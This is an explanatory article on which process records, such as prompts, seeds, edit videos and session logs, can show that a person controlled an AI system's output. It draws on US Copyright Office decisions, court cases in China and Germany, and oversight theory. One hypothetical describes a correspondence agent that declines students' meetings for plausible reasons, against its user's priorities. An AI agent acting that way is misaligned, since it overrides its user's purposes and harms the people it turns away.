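# What records could show that a human meaningfully controlled an AI system's output

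## What must be shown before a person can be said to have controlled an AI's output?

Public bodies already have to decide whether a person or an AI system determined a given output. Copyright offices ask who gave a picture its form, patent offices ask who had the idea for an invention, and courts ask whether a manager actually made a decision that software had proposed. They rely largely on process records, meaning any record of how an output came about, such as prompts, settings, intermediate versions, edits or a screen recording. The same question now arises for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. In each case, the question is whether the person had control, meaning the ability to determine the output's important features intentionally and predictably, including by stopping or changing the output.

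Finding out how a work was made requires evidence beyond the work itself. Suppose two people each publish a picture of a cat reading a newspaper. One typed a single line into an image generator and kept the first result. The other drew the cat, fed the drawing to the same program, corrected the light and pose area by area, and repainted the paws by hand. The pictures may look alike, and someone who has only the pictures cannot tell which person decided how the cat would look. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes the same difficulty in scholarship, where plagiarism and invented data leave traces that a reviewer can find but an argument developed with AI help does not.

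### From a prompt to an output

A generative model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that a program using them can turn inputs into plausible text, images or sound. The user supplies a prompt, usually a description of what she wants, but the output also depends on chance. An image generator such as Midjourney starts from random visual noise and removes it step by step so that the picture comes to fit the prompt. A number called the seed sets the starting noise, so repeating a prompt with the same seed gives nearly the same picture, and changing the seed gives a different one. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats.

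The prompt therefore determines some features of the output, while the weights and the noise determine the rest. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office describes giving Google's Gemini a prompt of more than forty words asking for a bespectacled cat in a robe, with a pipe, a Sunday newspaper, fog and "highly detailed wood". The output included the cat and the pipe but not the wood. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the program filled them in, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. A second run of the same prompt produced a very different cat. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author, though it tied this conclusion to the technology of January 2025 and left room to revise it.

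Fixing the seed would not have changed that conclusion, because it lets a person generate the same cat again but does not let her choose its breed. Control does require her to foresee the features that matter, though not every detail. Some commenters had pointed out to the Office that Jackson Pollock could not know where each drop of paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body.

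An AI agent is a program that runs a model of the same kind in a loop. The model produces an instruction for a tool, the program executes it and feeds the result back, and the model produces the next instruction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each item herself, she would lose the time she meant to save. Mistakes also do more harm than they do with pictures, because she can throw away a bad picture, but an email the agent has sent is already with its recipient.

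### Effort, influence, selection, approval

Process records often contain good evidence of something close to control. Four things in particular pass for it, and each can occur without it.

Effort is the easiest thing to document, but it does not establish control. If an editor spends a weekend writing style rules into a settings field that the program ignores, her drafts show that she worked, but not that she affected the output. US copyright law does not protect labour as such, which is why the 624 prompts that the artist Jason Allen reported entering for one picture did not decide his case.

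Causal influence means only that the output would have been different without the person. A passer-by who knocks the keyboard and changes an image generator's seed from 123 to 124 changes the whole picture without intentionally determining anything about it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites a case from the debate on weapons in which an operator must push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator is indispensable to the causal chain but doesn't have enough information or options to steer anything.

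The U.S. Copyright Office has concluded that choosing one output among uncontrolled options is not authorship. It agreed with the law professor Daniel Gervais, who compared the user to a customer who walks into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one. The customer has selected the painting but contributed nothing to it. A publishers' association disagreed, arguing that a user who keeps prompting until the picture is right resembles a painter who keeps reworking a canvas. The Authors Guild answered that the user is spinning a roulette wheel. The Office sided with the Guild and compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again.

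That seems too quick as a general rule, because evidence can show which comparison fits a given case. Suppose a user asks for the cat in a picture to be ginger, and only its fur changes. Her revision did what she meant it to do, and a series of such revisions looks a good deal like painting. If the pose, the room and the light all change too, the roulette wheel is the better comparison. A record of the successive versions and the requests that led to them could distinguish these cases, which the number of prompts cannot do.

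Approving an output does not amount to controlling it if the approval cannot change what happens. Suppose a clerk clicks "accept" on a finished letter that the system would have sent an hour later anyway. The click leaves an approval record, an entry showing that a named person accepted an output at a given time. The record is accurate, but it does not show that the clerk controlled the letter. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such choices "pseudo-options" because the person only seems able to influence the system. In the Dutch courts, drivers accused the ride-hailing company Uber of token review, which is human review that takes place formally but does not affect the outcome. People seem to sense when they lack a meaningful choice. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed,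 and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

A person can also control an output without putting effort into it, changing it, choosing it from alternatives or signing an approval. For example, an engineer might watch a machine that she understands and that has a working stop button, see that all is well and do nothing. She still had control, because she could have stopped the machine and knew when she should.

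### Tracking and tracing

The fullest account of what control adds comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons. Campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to explain what such control requires. They started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extended that process to include machines and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

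The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that if those reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. A system can give good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but researchers noticed that it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

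A session log, the time-ordered record of one agent run with its instructions, tool calls, results and replies, shows what happened in one case, but tracking is a claim about what would have happened in other cases. Evidence of tracking therefore has to include variation, such as the same task run under a changed instruction, or a history of revised instructions set beside the agent's behaviour before and after each revision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to be responsive "demonstrably and verifiably", so a system that responds well but can't be shown to do so doesn't meet their definition.

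The records must also cover enough actions to reveal a pattern. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent handling a group leader's correspondence declines meetings for a week, each time for a sensible reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, even though the group leader considers supervising students one of her first duties. Each entry would pass inspection on its own, so a reviewer would have to compare the whole week's entries with her priorities to see the failure.

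The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that the same person also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody is in control in this case, because no one person meets both requirements. Evidence on tracing would therefore include a person's training, the warnings and test results she received, her written assignment and, best of all, her own prediction of what the system would do, dated before the run.

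Neither condition by itself requires control by a particular person. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators and still count as under human control, even if its operator has no say. That may be enough for public policy, but not for a court that has to decide whether a particular applicant or manager controlled a particular output. Baum and colleagues partly address this by tying the relevant reasons to the user's role, so that the agent should respond to what its user owes others as a supervisor, a colleague and an employee.

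### Three claims, and who has to prove them

People produce process records in support of three different claims, and evidence that is strong for one can be worthless for another.

A claim of authorship concerns the form of a finished work. Copyright protects AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office’s Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The U.S. Copyright Office relies on two older disputes that show when directing someone else's work counts as authorship. Commissioning a sculpture and giving the artist detailed suggestions did not make an organisation a joint author. A man who told a printer exactly how to rescale and combine a set of maps was the author of the result, because the printer's part was mechanical.

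When someone claims that a person really reviewed an individual decision, such as a refused loan or a closed account, it hardly matters who drafted the decision. The reviewer must have had the relevant facts, considered them, and been free to decide the other way.

Oversight means supervising, over time, a system that does the work itself. Sterz and colleagues hold that it is effective only if the supervisor has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Access permissions can help show her causal power, and records of what was on her screen can help show what she knew. Shift lengths are some evidence about her control over her own conduct, since anyone will lose attention if the work is dull enough. Hardly any records show intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the intervention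 must be feasible in the situation at hand, a requirement that formal job descriptions tend to miss. For example, a supervisor with full authority to halt a batch of payments does not have much oversight if she has only forty seconds to read it.

Records rarely settle any of these claims completely, so much depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In *AI to Learn 2.0*, Shintani (2026) describes a scheme for rating AI-assisted work that marks missing evidence as "unknown" and forbids reviewers to count it as either a pass or a fail. This is sound practice for a reviewer, but a registry or a court has to grant or refuse a claim even when evidence is missing, and it does so according to the burden of proof.

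The burden of proof does little harm when it falls on the party with the records. An artist who claims authorship has her own prompts and drafts, or could have kept them. But if a company's software closes a driver's account and he must prove that no human looked at his case, he will usually fail, because the company holds all the logs. In fairness, the company should have to show that someone did. Baum and colleagues defend a moral version of this idea, arguing that a student whom an AI agent kept away from supervision may demand an explanation, even if the group leader can no longer reconstruct why the agent did so.

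Whoever holds the records also has an interest in what they contain. Loi argues that even honest authors understate the part that AI played. They remember early AI help as scaffolding they later removed, or compare themselves with an imaginary colleague who accepted everything the AI produced. That interest can also change, so a supervisor who would have stressed her control to an auditor may deny it in court after an accident. A record made during the work is valuable partly because its maker did not yet know which account would later serve her interests.

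### Where authorship is a poor guide to oversight

Copyright law has the most practice in judging human contributions to AI output, but its tests are poorly suited to deciding whether someone controlled an agent. They determine who shaped the expression, and an overseer may shape none of it. US courts have held that supervising a work does not make the supervisor a joint author, yet supervising is all an overseer has to do. An author may also lack control. For example, a designer may draw every line of an advertisement and have no power over the agent that then posts it to ten thousand accounts.

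Scholars disagree about how close in time and space a person must be to an AI system's action to control it. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro insisted on a human decision shortly before each attack, while Roorda thought that careful advance planning could suffice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's principle that control does not require such closeness, but they doubt his application of it because existing military procedures do not ensure that commanders understand what they deploy. Baum and colleagues build on the same principle for AI agents. In their account, the user sets the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions for handing a case back to her, and inspects the results afterwards.

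Control is hard to judge from records when the overseer never intervened. An author's control leaves drafts, edits and discarded versions. But if an agent runs for a month without interruption, the session log may be identical whether its overseer read every entry and found nothing wrong or never opened the file. Evidence of her control has to come from elsewhere: the permissions she held, proof that the stop function worked, signs of what she read, and her response on another occasion when there was something to stop.

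## What does the US Copyright Office ask applicants to show?

The US Copyright Office sometimes asks applicants for drafts and discarded versions of their work, which artists usually have. It didn't need them in one of its first AI cases, a 2018 application from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler to register a picture he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The Office accepted that description and refused registration because only a human being can be an author. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The case offers little guidance on how a person could prove a contribution, since Thaler's application claimed none.

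In the United States, copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, so applicants could own a copyright without registering it. *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office's brief in the lawsuit brought by the artist Jason Allen, explains that a registration certificate creates a presumption in court that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated on the certificate are correct. Anyone who disputes those facts then has to disprove them. Because a sentence or two that an applicant typed into a form can shift the burden of proof in this way, it matters a good deal whether anyone checked it.

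### Disclosure and disclaimer

The current rules date from a March 2023 policy statement on works containing AI-generated material (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). Applicants must disclose such material and briefly explain what a human contributed. If the AI-generated part is more than *de minimis* (trivial), they must also include a disclaimer, a statement that excludes that part from the claim.

The applicant fills in two fields of the Office's standard form. She describes the human contribution, such as the text of a book or the arrangement of its pictures, under "Author Created", and what the AI system generated under "Material Excluded". She may add an explanation in a note to the examiner, but she should not list the AI system or the company behind it as an author. An applicant who doesn't know what to write may state only that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will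 contact her. Sometimes it will tell her that she has nothing to disclaim.

None of this requires the applicant to submit a record of the process, such as prompts, drafts or settings. When the Office refused Allen's application, it said that a disclaimer "does not call for a detailed list of the tools used" or of the share each tool produced. The Office treats AI output much as it treats other material an applicant can't claim. For example, someone who publishes a new edition of a very old novel, with her own introduction and illustrations, must disclaim the novel. The Office has asked applicants to separate new matter from old since at least 1909.

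A disclaimer is a sensible way to tell the public who owns what, but it shows only which parts the applicant says are hers and which she attributes to the program. An examiner who reads "text by the author, images generated by artificial intelligence" cannot tell from the form whether a language model also wrote the text.

An applicant who did not disclose AI material can correct the application while it is pending, or file a supplementary registration afterwards. If she does neither, the Office may cancel the registration, and a court may disregard it if she knowingly gave false information.

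In February 2023, the Office cancelled its registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by the artist Kris Kashtanova, and replaced it with a narrower one. After registering the book, the Office had discovered that Kashtanova made the images with Midjourney, through trial and error involving "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The new registration covered the text and the way the text and images were selected and arranged, but not the images themselves. The Office added that Kashtanova's own edits to individual images could count as human authorship. In later decisions, the Office has also split works into parts and asked who determined each.

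### Questions, refusal and two reconsiderations

An examiner who doubts a claim writes to the applicant with questions. If the answers show that the work includes material the applicant can't claim, the examiner invites her to limit the claim. If she declines, the Office refuses registration and gives its reasons. She may then request reconsideration, and may do so a second time if the first request fails. The second decision is final within the Office, but she can then sue in federal court.

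The court, however, generally sees only the administrative record, the documents the Office had when it decided. An artist who holds back her best evidence from the examiner can't count on showing it to a judge later, and her last good opportunity to submit it is the second request for reconsideration. The court asks whether the Office acted arbitrarily or without substantial evidence, a standard that favours the Office on questions of fact. The government also argues that an applicant who wins is entitled only to renewed consideration, because a court cannot order the Office to issue a certificate.

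### What counts besides prompts

In January 2025 the Office explained which human contributions it accepts. It had received more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether AI output can be copyrighted. The Office reported that the vast majority of commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI can't be copyrighted, but they disagreed about output that a person had contributed to.

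The Copyright Office's conclusion that prompts alone give too little control rests on an old distinction in copyright law between ideas, which nobody can own, and their expression, which an author can. For example, "a happy white rabbit in front of a rainbow" is an idea, while the tilt of the rabbit's head and the width of the rainbow's stripes are expression, which an image generator usually supplies. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office considered whether users could gain enough control by adding detail to a prompt, giving some words more weight than others or revising the prompt repeatedly. None of these methods persuaded it, because the programs still added and omitted things.

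The Office based its answer about Jackson Pollock's paint drops on the general rule that what matters is human control "rather than the predictability of the outcome". But control is hard to separate from predictability in practice, and the Office itself uses predictability as a measure of control. Its main evidence that prompters lack control is that the same prompt yields very different pictures, so the prompter can't predict the result.

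One way a person can still claim part of an AI output is to give the program her own work, so long as that work remains visible in the output. Kashtanova did this with another picture, *Rose Enigma*, by drawing a masked face with roses and giving the drawing to an image generator along with a prompt. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of stems and rosebuds, and the placement of four leaves. The Office registered the picture, and Kashtanova disclaimed what the program had added, including the realistic, three-dimensional look of the lips and rosebuds and the lighting in the background.

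This is probably the easiest contribution to prove. Anyone can compare the drawing with the output and see what carried over, without knowing anything about the model or how many prompts the artist tried. The artist still needs to show that she made the drawing and that it existed before the output was generated.

Copyright can also protect selection and arrangement, as in *Zarya of the Dawn*, where a person decided which images went with which words and in what order. It can protect modifications too, if the changes are themselves creative, and the natural evidence for these is the image before and after the person's edits. In either case, protection covers only what the person added. For example, someone who repaints the sky in a generated landscape may own the copyright in the sky but not in the rest of the image.

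The Office would reconsider its view of prompts if a program followed instructions so closely that it no longer filled in gaps. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) highlights the less quoted half of this remark, that the technology could also reduce people's influence over expression. For example, a program that expands a five-word request into a detailed scene before drawing it may produce a better picture but leave fewer of the decisions to its user.

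### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney, won a prize at a state fair in 2022. He applied to register it on 21 September that year, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. National media had covered the picture, and the Office learned that he had used Midjourney. The examiner asked him to describe how he had worked with the program and to supply his exact prompts. The Office later wrote to ask for the image he had accepted from Midjourney and his edited version.

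Allen supplied the images but withheld the prompts. He said disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. Instead, he described the types of prompt he had used, which covered the overall subject, the kind of scene, the genre, the tone, how lifelike the image should be, the use of colour, the composition and the style or era. He also mentioned adjusting Midjourney's settings, but didn't say which ones or why.

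By his account, he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four candidate images. He picked one, used the "variations" feature to get four more that resembled it in style and composition, and eventually settled on an image he found "acceptable". He enlarged it, corrected flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

The examiner accepted that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the generated image and offered to consider a registration limited to his additions. Allen declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused the application and then denied both of his requests for reconsideration. The second denial came in September 2023, and Allen sued a year later.

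Allen presents the 624 attempts as evidence of how persistently he directed the work, but the Office took them as a sign that he could not determine the result. It observed that Midjourney users may need hundreds of tries to get a satisfactory image, and a person who controlled the image would not have to keep asking.

The number of prompts alone doesn't show whether Allen controlled the image. An examiner would need the prompts in order, with the images each one produced, to tell whether he was correcting the output or getting good results by chance. Only Allen could supply this sequence, and he chose to keep his method secret.

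The government filled the gap with general evidence about Midjourney. The company's instructions at the time warned that the program did not understand grammar or words as people do, that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that "anything you leave out will be randomized". In sample outputs also in the record, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes. Another prompt asked for a happy rabbit with low ears, but Midjourney returned several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy.

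This is good evidence about what Midjourney usually did with short prompts, but weaker evidence about Allen's prompts, which may have been much longer. The U.S. Copyright Office conceded in its brief that it could not compare his final prompt with the image, but argued that any description of so complex a picture leaves out important elements. Allen had never claimed to have specified the number of figures, the colours of their dresses or the position of the lights. The Office seems right about the picture as a whole. But if no prompt could have been detailed enough, the examiner's request for the exact wording could have mattered only for particular features that Allen asked for and got.

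Allen replied by comparing himself to a photographer. He argued that photographers own their pictures even though a camera makes the image and luck often decides what is in it. He cited court decisions on photographs and a 1951 decision on engravings copied from old paintings. The judges in the 1951 case remarked that if a clap of thunder makes a copyist's hand slip, the copyist may adopt the accidental variation as his own. Allen argued that he could likewise adopt what Midjourney had produced.

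The government responded that randomness does not bar copyright, but that it shows how much of a picture came from the program. Photographers don't own everything in their pictures either. In a dispute over a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church, an appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church. The copyist made the slip with his own hand, while Allen wanted to adopt something a program had made.

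The government has the better argument about the thunderclap, but the comparison with photography is harder to dismiss. In the 1884 case that confirmed copyright for photographs, the photographer had posed his sitter, chosen the draperies and arranged the light. A tourist with a phone does far less, but still decides where to stand and when to press the button, and could say beforehand roughly what the picture will contain. Allen would have needed to show that he could roughly predict his image's contents as well, and a list of prompt types is not evidence of that.

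The government limited the scope of the case in a footnote to its brief, writing that the dispute "does not concern newer generation AI models", released in early 2025, which let users revise an image step by step in plain English. It added that nothing in the record suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept or reject an entire image. The claim that he could only accept or reject somewhat understates what he could do, because the government also described the variations feature as carrying over the style and composition of an image he had picked. He still could not change one dress and keep everything else while prompting.

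The Office published its conclusions about prompts on 29 January 2025, just before the models in the footnote came out. A government victory in Colorado would therefore not settle whether a series of successful plain-English edits amounts to control. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, but none was known by early December.

### Thirty-five edits to a slice of cheese

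While Allen was trying to register his whole picture, another applicant succeeded with a smaller claim. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-generation software company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by generating an image and then reworking it by inpainting. In inpainting, the user marks one area of a picture and describes what should be there, and the program regenerates only that area. The Office refused registration in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke asked it to reconsider and sent a time-lapse video showing about 35 of these edits. In January 2025 the Office registered the picture, with the claim limited to the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material.

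| | *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | *A Single Piece of American Cheese* |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the record | At least 624 prompts, by Allen's account | About 35 regional edits |
| What the person could change | The prompt and settings, then a choice among whole images; details later in Photoshop | One marked area at a time, with the rest of the picture left in place |
| What he claimed | The entire image, with no disclaimer | Selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material |
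| What he showed | A description of the types of prompt, the image he accepted and the edited version | A time-lapse video of the edits |
| Outcome | Refused, then refused again on both requests for reconsideration | Refused, then registered on reconsideration |

The picture did not change between August and January, but by January the Office had seen how Keirsey made it. This suggests that the first refusal was due more to a lack of evidence of Keirsey's contribution than to the contribution itself being absent.

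The outcomes differed partly because Keirsey claimed less. The government wrote that Allen likely could have registered his picture too if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. His certificate would then have covered his own later changes. Comparing the two files therefore can't isolate how much a video helps an application, because the applicants differed in what they claimed as well as in what they showed.

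For its length, though, Keirsey's record was better evidence. With inpainting, a person can mark the top of a head, ask for cheese there and leave the face alone. A video of that edit shows the chosen area and the picture before and after, so a viewer can see what the person's decision changed. Thirty-five edits recorded this way are better evidence than 624 attempts whose effects nobody outside Allen's studio has seen. The video was also made during the work, whereas Allen wrote his description of the prompts in answer to an examiner who already doubted him.

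In its report the same month, the Office had noted that tools like this, which regenerate a chosen region, can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements, while prompts alone do not. It added that whether the result is original enough depends on the case. The wording of Keirsey's registration fits that reasoning. He chose where things went, but the program determined what each strand of hair or fold of cheese looked like, and he got no exclusive right in those details.

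Critics objected that the finished picture differed little from the program's first image and that the Office had set the bar low. The second objection is really to the law, since the Supreme Court requires only a minimal degree of creativity. The first is more serious. If the program's first image already contained most of the composition, Keirsey's edits look more like modifications to someone else's arrangement than an arrangement of his own, and a narrower claim would have been more accurate. Settling this requires comparing the first and last frames of the video to judge how much of the layout is due to him, rather than counting his edits. His certificate creates only a presumption, so anyone he accused of copying the picture could raise this point.

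Invoke has applied this lesson in a feature called Provenance Records, which documents the steps a user takes in making an image so that she can support a claim of authorship. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its editor gives users control, but the idea is sound, since few artists would think to film themselves working in case an examiner asks. Such a log is most useful if it keeps the intermediate images along with the list of actions. An examiner can learn from an entry like "Regenerated region 12" that the user did something, but she needs the images from before and after to judge whether the result was what the user intended.

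### Six thousand registrations and few questions

Keirsey's certificate is one of many. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. By April 2026 the figure had passed 6,000, according to remarks by the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, reported in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Allen's complaint that the Office is trying to keep AI-assisted works off the register.

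The Office examines roughly half a million applications a year, so it would have handled about a million and a half in the three years after the 2023 guidance. The 6,000 registrations are only about 0.4 per cent of those. Perhaps very few applicants used AI for more than trivial parts of their work, or perhaps many used it and didn't disclose it. The Office's figures don't show which is true, because they count only people who disclosed. Even before the guidance, some applicants had failed to declare AI material on the form while naming an AI program in the work's title or acknowledgments.

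The volume of applications also limits how closely the Office can examine each one. The Office says it relies on the application and its correspondence with the applicant. As a result, the Copyright Alliance's *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work* notes, it is ultimately up to applicants to disclose AI-generated content. Allen did not disclose his, and his application drew questions because his picture had been in the news. If he had made the same image in the same way but had not won a prize, an examiner might well have taken it for an ordinary digital painting and registered it in full.

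This is unfair to applicants who disclose their use of AI. They invite questions and get a limited claim, while someone who says nothing about an obscure picture will probably get a certificate for all of it. The legal scholar Cooper (2025), in *Why the US Copyright Office’s AI Copyrightability Report is dysfunctional*, recalls having argued a year earlier that the Office's approach was "unauditable", which is a fair description for routine registrations. The Office could ask a random sample of all applicants, including those who declare no AI, for a few drafts or working files. Sampling one application in a hundred would mean sending about 5,000 letters a year, a real burden, but it would give the Office its first estimate of how many applicants don't disclose their use of AI.

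For now, the closest scrutiny is likely to come from opponents in court. A company accused of copying a registered picture has good reason to ask how the owner made it, and can demand the owner's files as part of the lawsuit.

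## Which records of the creative process have courts accepted?

Courts in China, Germany, the Czech Republic and Italy have heard cases in which someone copied an AI-generated work and the person who had written the prompts claimed to be its author. The claimants had to prove authorship, and most failed. Some could not reliably show how they had made the work. A claimant in Munich submitted all his prompts but lost because the court found that the program had made the decisions that mattered.

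### A picture generated twice

In February 2023, a Chinese user named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu, tagged as an AI illustration. A few days later, a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that the platform adds to downloaded pictures. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court awarded him the apology and 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

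Li's main evidence was the original image file and a video in which he generated the picture again. He made the video afterwards, so it was a reconstruction rather than a contemporaneous record of his work.

In the video, Li downloads Stable Diffusion and two models to run in it, a main one for Asian faces and a smaller add-on for girls in traditional Chinese dress. He enters a prompt of about 25 terms, including perfect skin, reddish-brown plaits, film grain and golden hour. He adds a much longer negative prompt of things to keep out of the picture, such as missing fingers and watermarks. Then he sets the program to remove noise in 33 steps, the seed to 2692150200, and the guidance scale, which governs how closely the program follows the prompt, to 9. After the program returns a first picture, Li reduces the weight of the add-on model to 0.75, then lowers the seed by one, then adds nine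 terms to the prompt, including shy, cool pose and looking at the camera. After this last change, the program produces the picture that Liu had used.

The match made this strong evidence because someone who had only the published picture might have guessed the prompt, but would have been very unlikely to guess the ten-digit seed, two models and settings as well. Those details must have survived from the original session. The Beijing Internet Court reasoned more simply. Li had labelled the picture as AI-made and could regenerate it from his own prompts and parameters, and there was no evidence to the contrary. Liu could not offer any, having found the picture through a web search without being able to name its source.

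Still, the match proves less than the court inferred, because it confirms the final prompt and settings but not who wrote them. Li admitted copying nearly all of the negative prompt from an online forum, and someone who had copied all the prompts and settings, including the seed, could have given the same demonstration.

The match doesn't confirm the order of Li's revisions either. The court relied on his repeated additions of terms and changes to parameters after the first picture as a sign of aesthetic choice and personal judgment. But the evidence it listed included an original file only for the final picture, so it apparently had only Li's own account of the earlier steps.

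Even if Li's account is fully accurate, his three revisions differ considerably as evidence of control. Lowering the seed by one only produced another random variation, while asking for the woman to look at the camera was a specific request, and a viewer can check whether the image follows it.

During the trial, Li also changed individual terms and parameters and got different pictures. The court concluded that the picture was not a "mechanical intellectual achievement", its term for something that comes out the same whoever makes it. The demonstration is a fair answer to the point about mechanical work, but it shows only that Li's changes affected the output, not that Li controlled it.

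### Reconstructions that failed

The same court did not accept a reconstruction in a later case, which it announced in September 2025 after an appeal court upheld the decision. Zhou, a content creator who had worked with a Beijing technology company, posted a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" in a WeChat group chat. The company then used the picture in promotions on several platforms. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had no records from the original session and offered only attempts made during the lawsuit to recreate the picture.

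Zhou based these attempts on a description that the software generated from the finished picture of the pendant, not on the original prompts. They therefore contained only what the software could read from the picture, and anyone with a copy, including the company, could have produced them. Li's reconstruction contained information that the published picture did not reveal. This difference explains the two outcomes better than timing does, since both reconstructions came late.

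The company also argued that the two sides had chosen the material and worked on the prompts together. Even a perfect regeneration would have shown only which prompt produced the picture, not who thought of it. Dated messages between the partners might have shown that. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* adds that the court found Zhou's recreations lacking in consistency and comparability with the original process. This standard is hard to meet for someone who has lost the records of that process, because only the picture is left to compare a recreation with.

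In August 2023, the designer Feng used AI tools to design a series called "Illusory Wings Transparent Art Chair", which she published on Xiaohongshu. Dongshan, a company from Zhangjiagang, proposed a collaboration, and she turned it down. The company then brought out a "Butterfly Chair", and she sued. Feng tried to regenerate her work at the hearing, but the court dismissed all her claims in *Feng v. Dongshan* (2025). Zhang and Li (2026), in *AI-generated Content*, explain that she had not kept the original records and that the regenerated image differed significantly from the one in dispute.

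Dongshan's approach to Feng is decent evidence that the company regarded the design as hers, but it doesn't show how much of the design came from her and how much from the program. The failed demonstration doesn't show that she contributed little, because an honest designer may no longer have the old seed or the old version of the software. She lost because she had the burden of proof and the evidence of her contribution was incomplete.

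This was hard on both claimants, who had made their images before the Beijing court decided Li's case in November 2023 and had little reason to expect that anyone would ask for their logs. But if the courts had accepted their word, anyone who could describe a picture could have claimed it.

Zhang and Li attribute the different outcomes for Li and Feng to the evidence alone, not to a change in the legal standard. That is mostly right, but the court in Feng's case seems to have asked for somewhat more. It looked for "original intellectual input", which a user could show through personal choices and substantial contributions to features such as layout, proportion, perspective, colour or lines. The judges in Li's case had conceded that the lines and colours basically came from the model, so he might have had more trouble under the later wording, even with his video.

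Commenting on Zhou's case, Judge Wang Yanjie said creators can use prompts, iterations, sketches, and records of what they selected and modified to explain how they worked. The judge also advised them to get into the habit of "leaving traces of the process". In the judge's view, using AI takes much less intellectual effort than using a brush or drawing software, so courts have to look more closely at each case.

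As in the American cases, prompts are weak evidence without the images they produced, and a sketch helps only if the artist can date it. Keeping these records by hand is inconvenient. Linklaters suggests that AI tool companies should add features that save prompts, logs and iterations automatically, much as Invoke has done with its Provenance Records.

In 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague had even less evidence than the Chinese courts. The claimant wanted a law firm to stop using an image that an AI system had generated for his website. He offered only his own statement that he had written the prompt, with nothing to corroborate it, and he lost. Li's account also came from Li, but the court could check it against a picture that was already public.

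### Three logos in Munich

Better records might have saved the claims of Feng, Zhou and the man in Prague, but they would not have helped the claimant in AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a Munich Local Court judgment of 13 February 2026. He had generated three logos for his personal website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own site. The two had been arguing about whether copyright could protect AI output, and the claimant had warned the defendant that using the logos would lead to a lawsuit. The judge suspected that they were litigating partly out of scholarly interest but let the case proceed.

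The claimant filed his prompts for each logo, and the defendant does not seem to have challenged them. They disagreed about what the prompts showed about his role. The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who chips away at a stone, checking at each stage whether it matches his idea. The defendant compared him to a client who places an order with someone else, and argued that no user can foresee what the program will produce or retrace how it got there.

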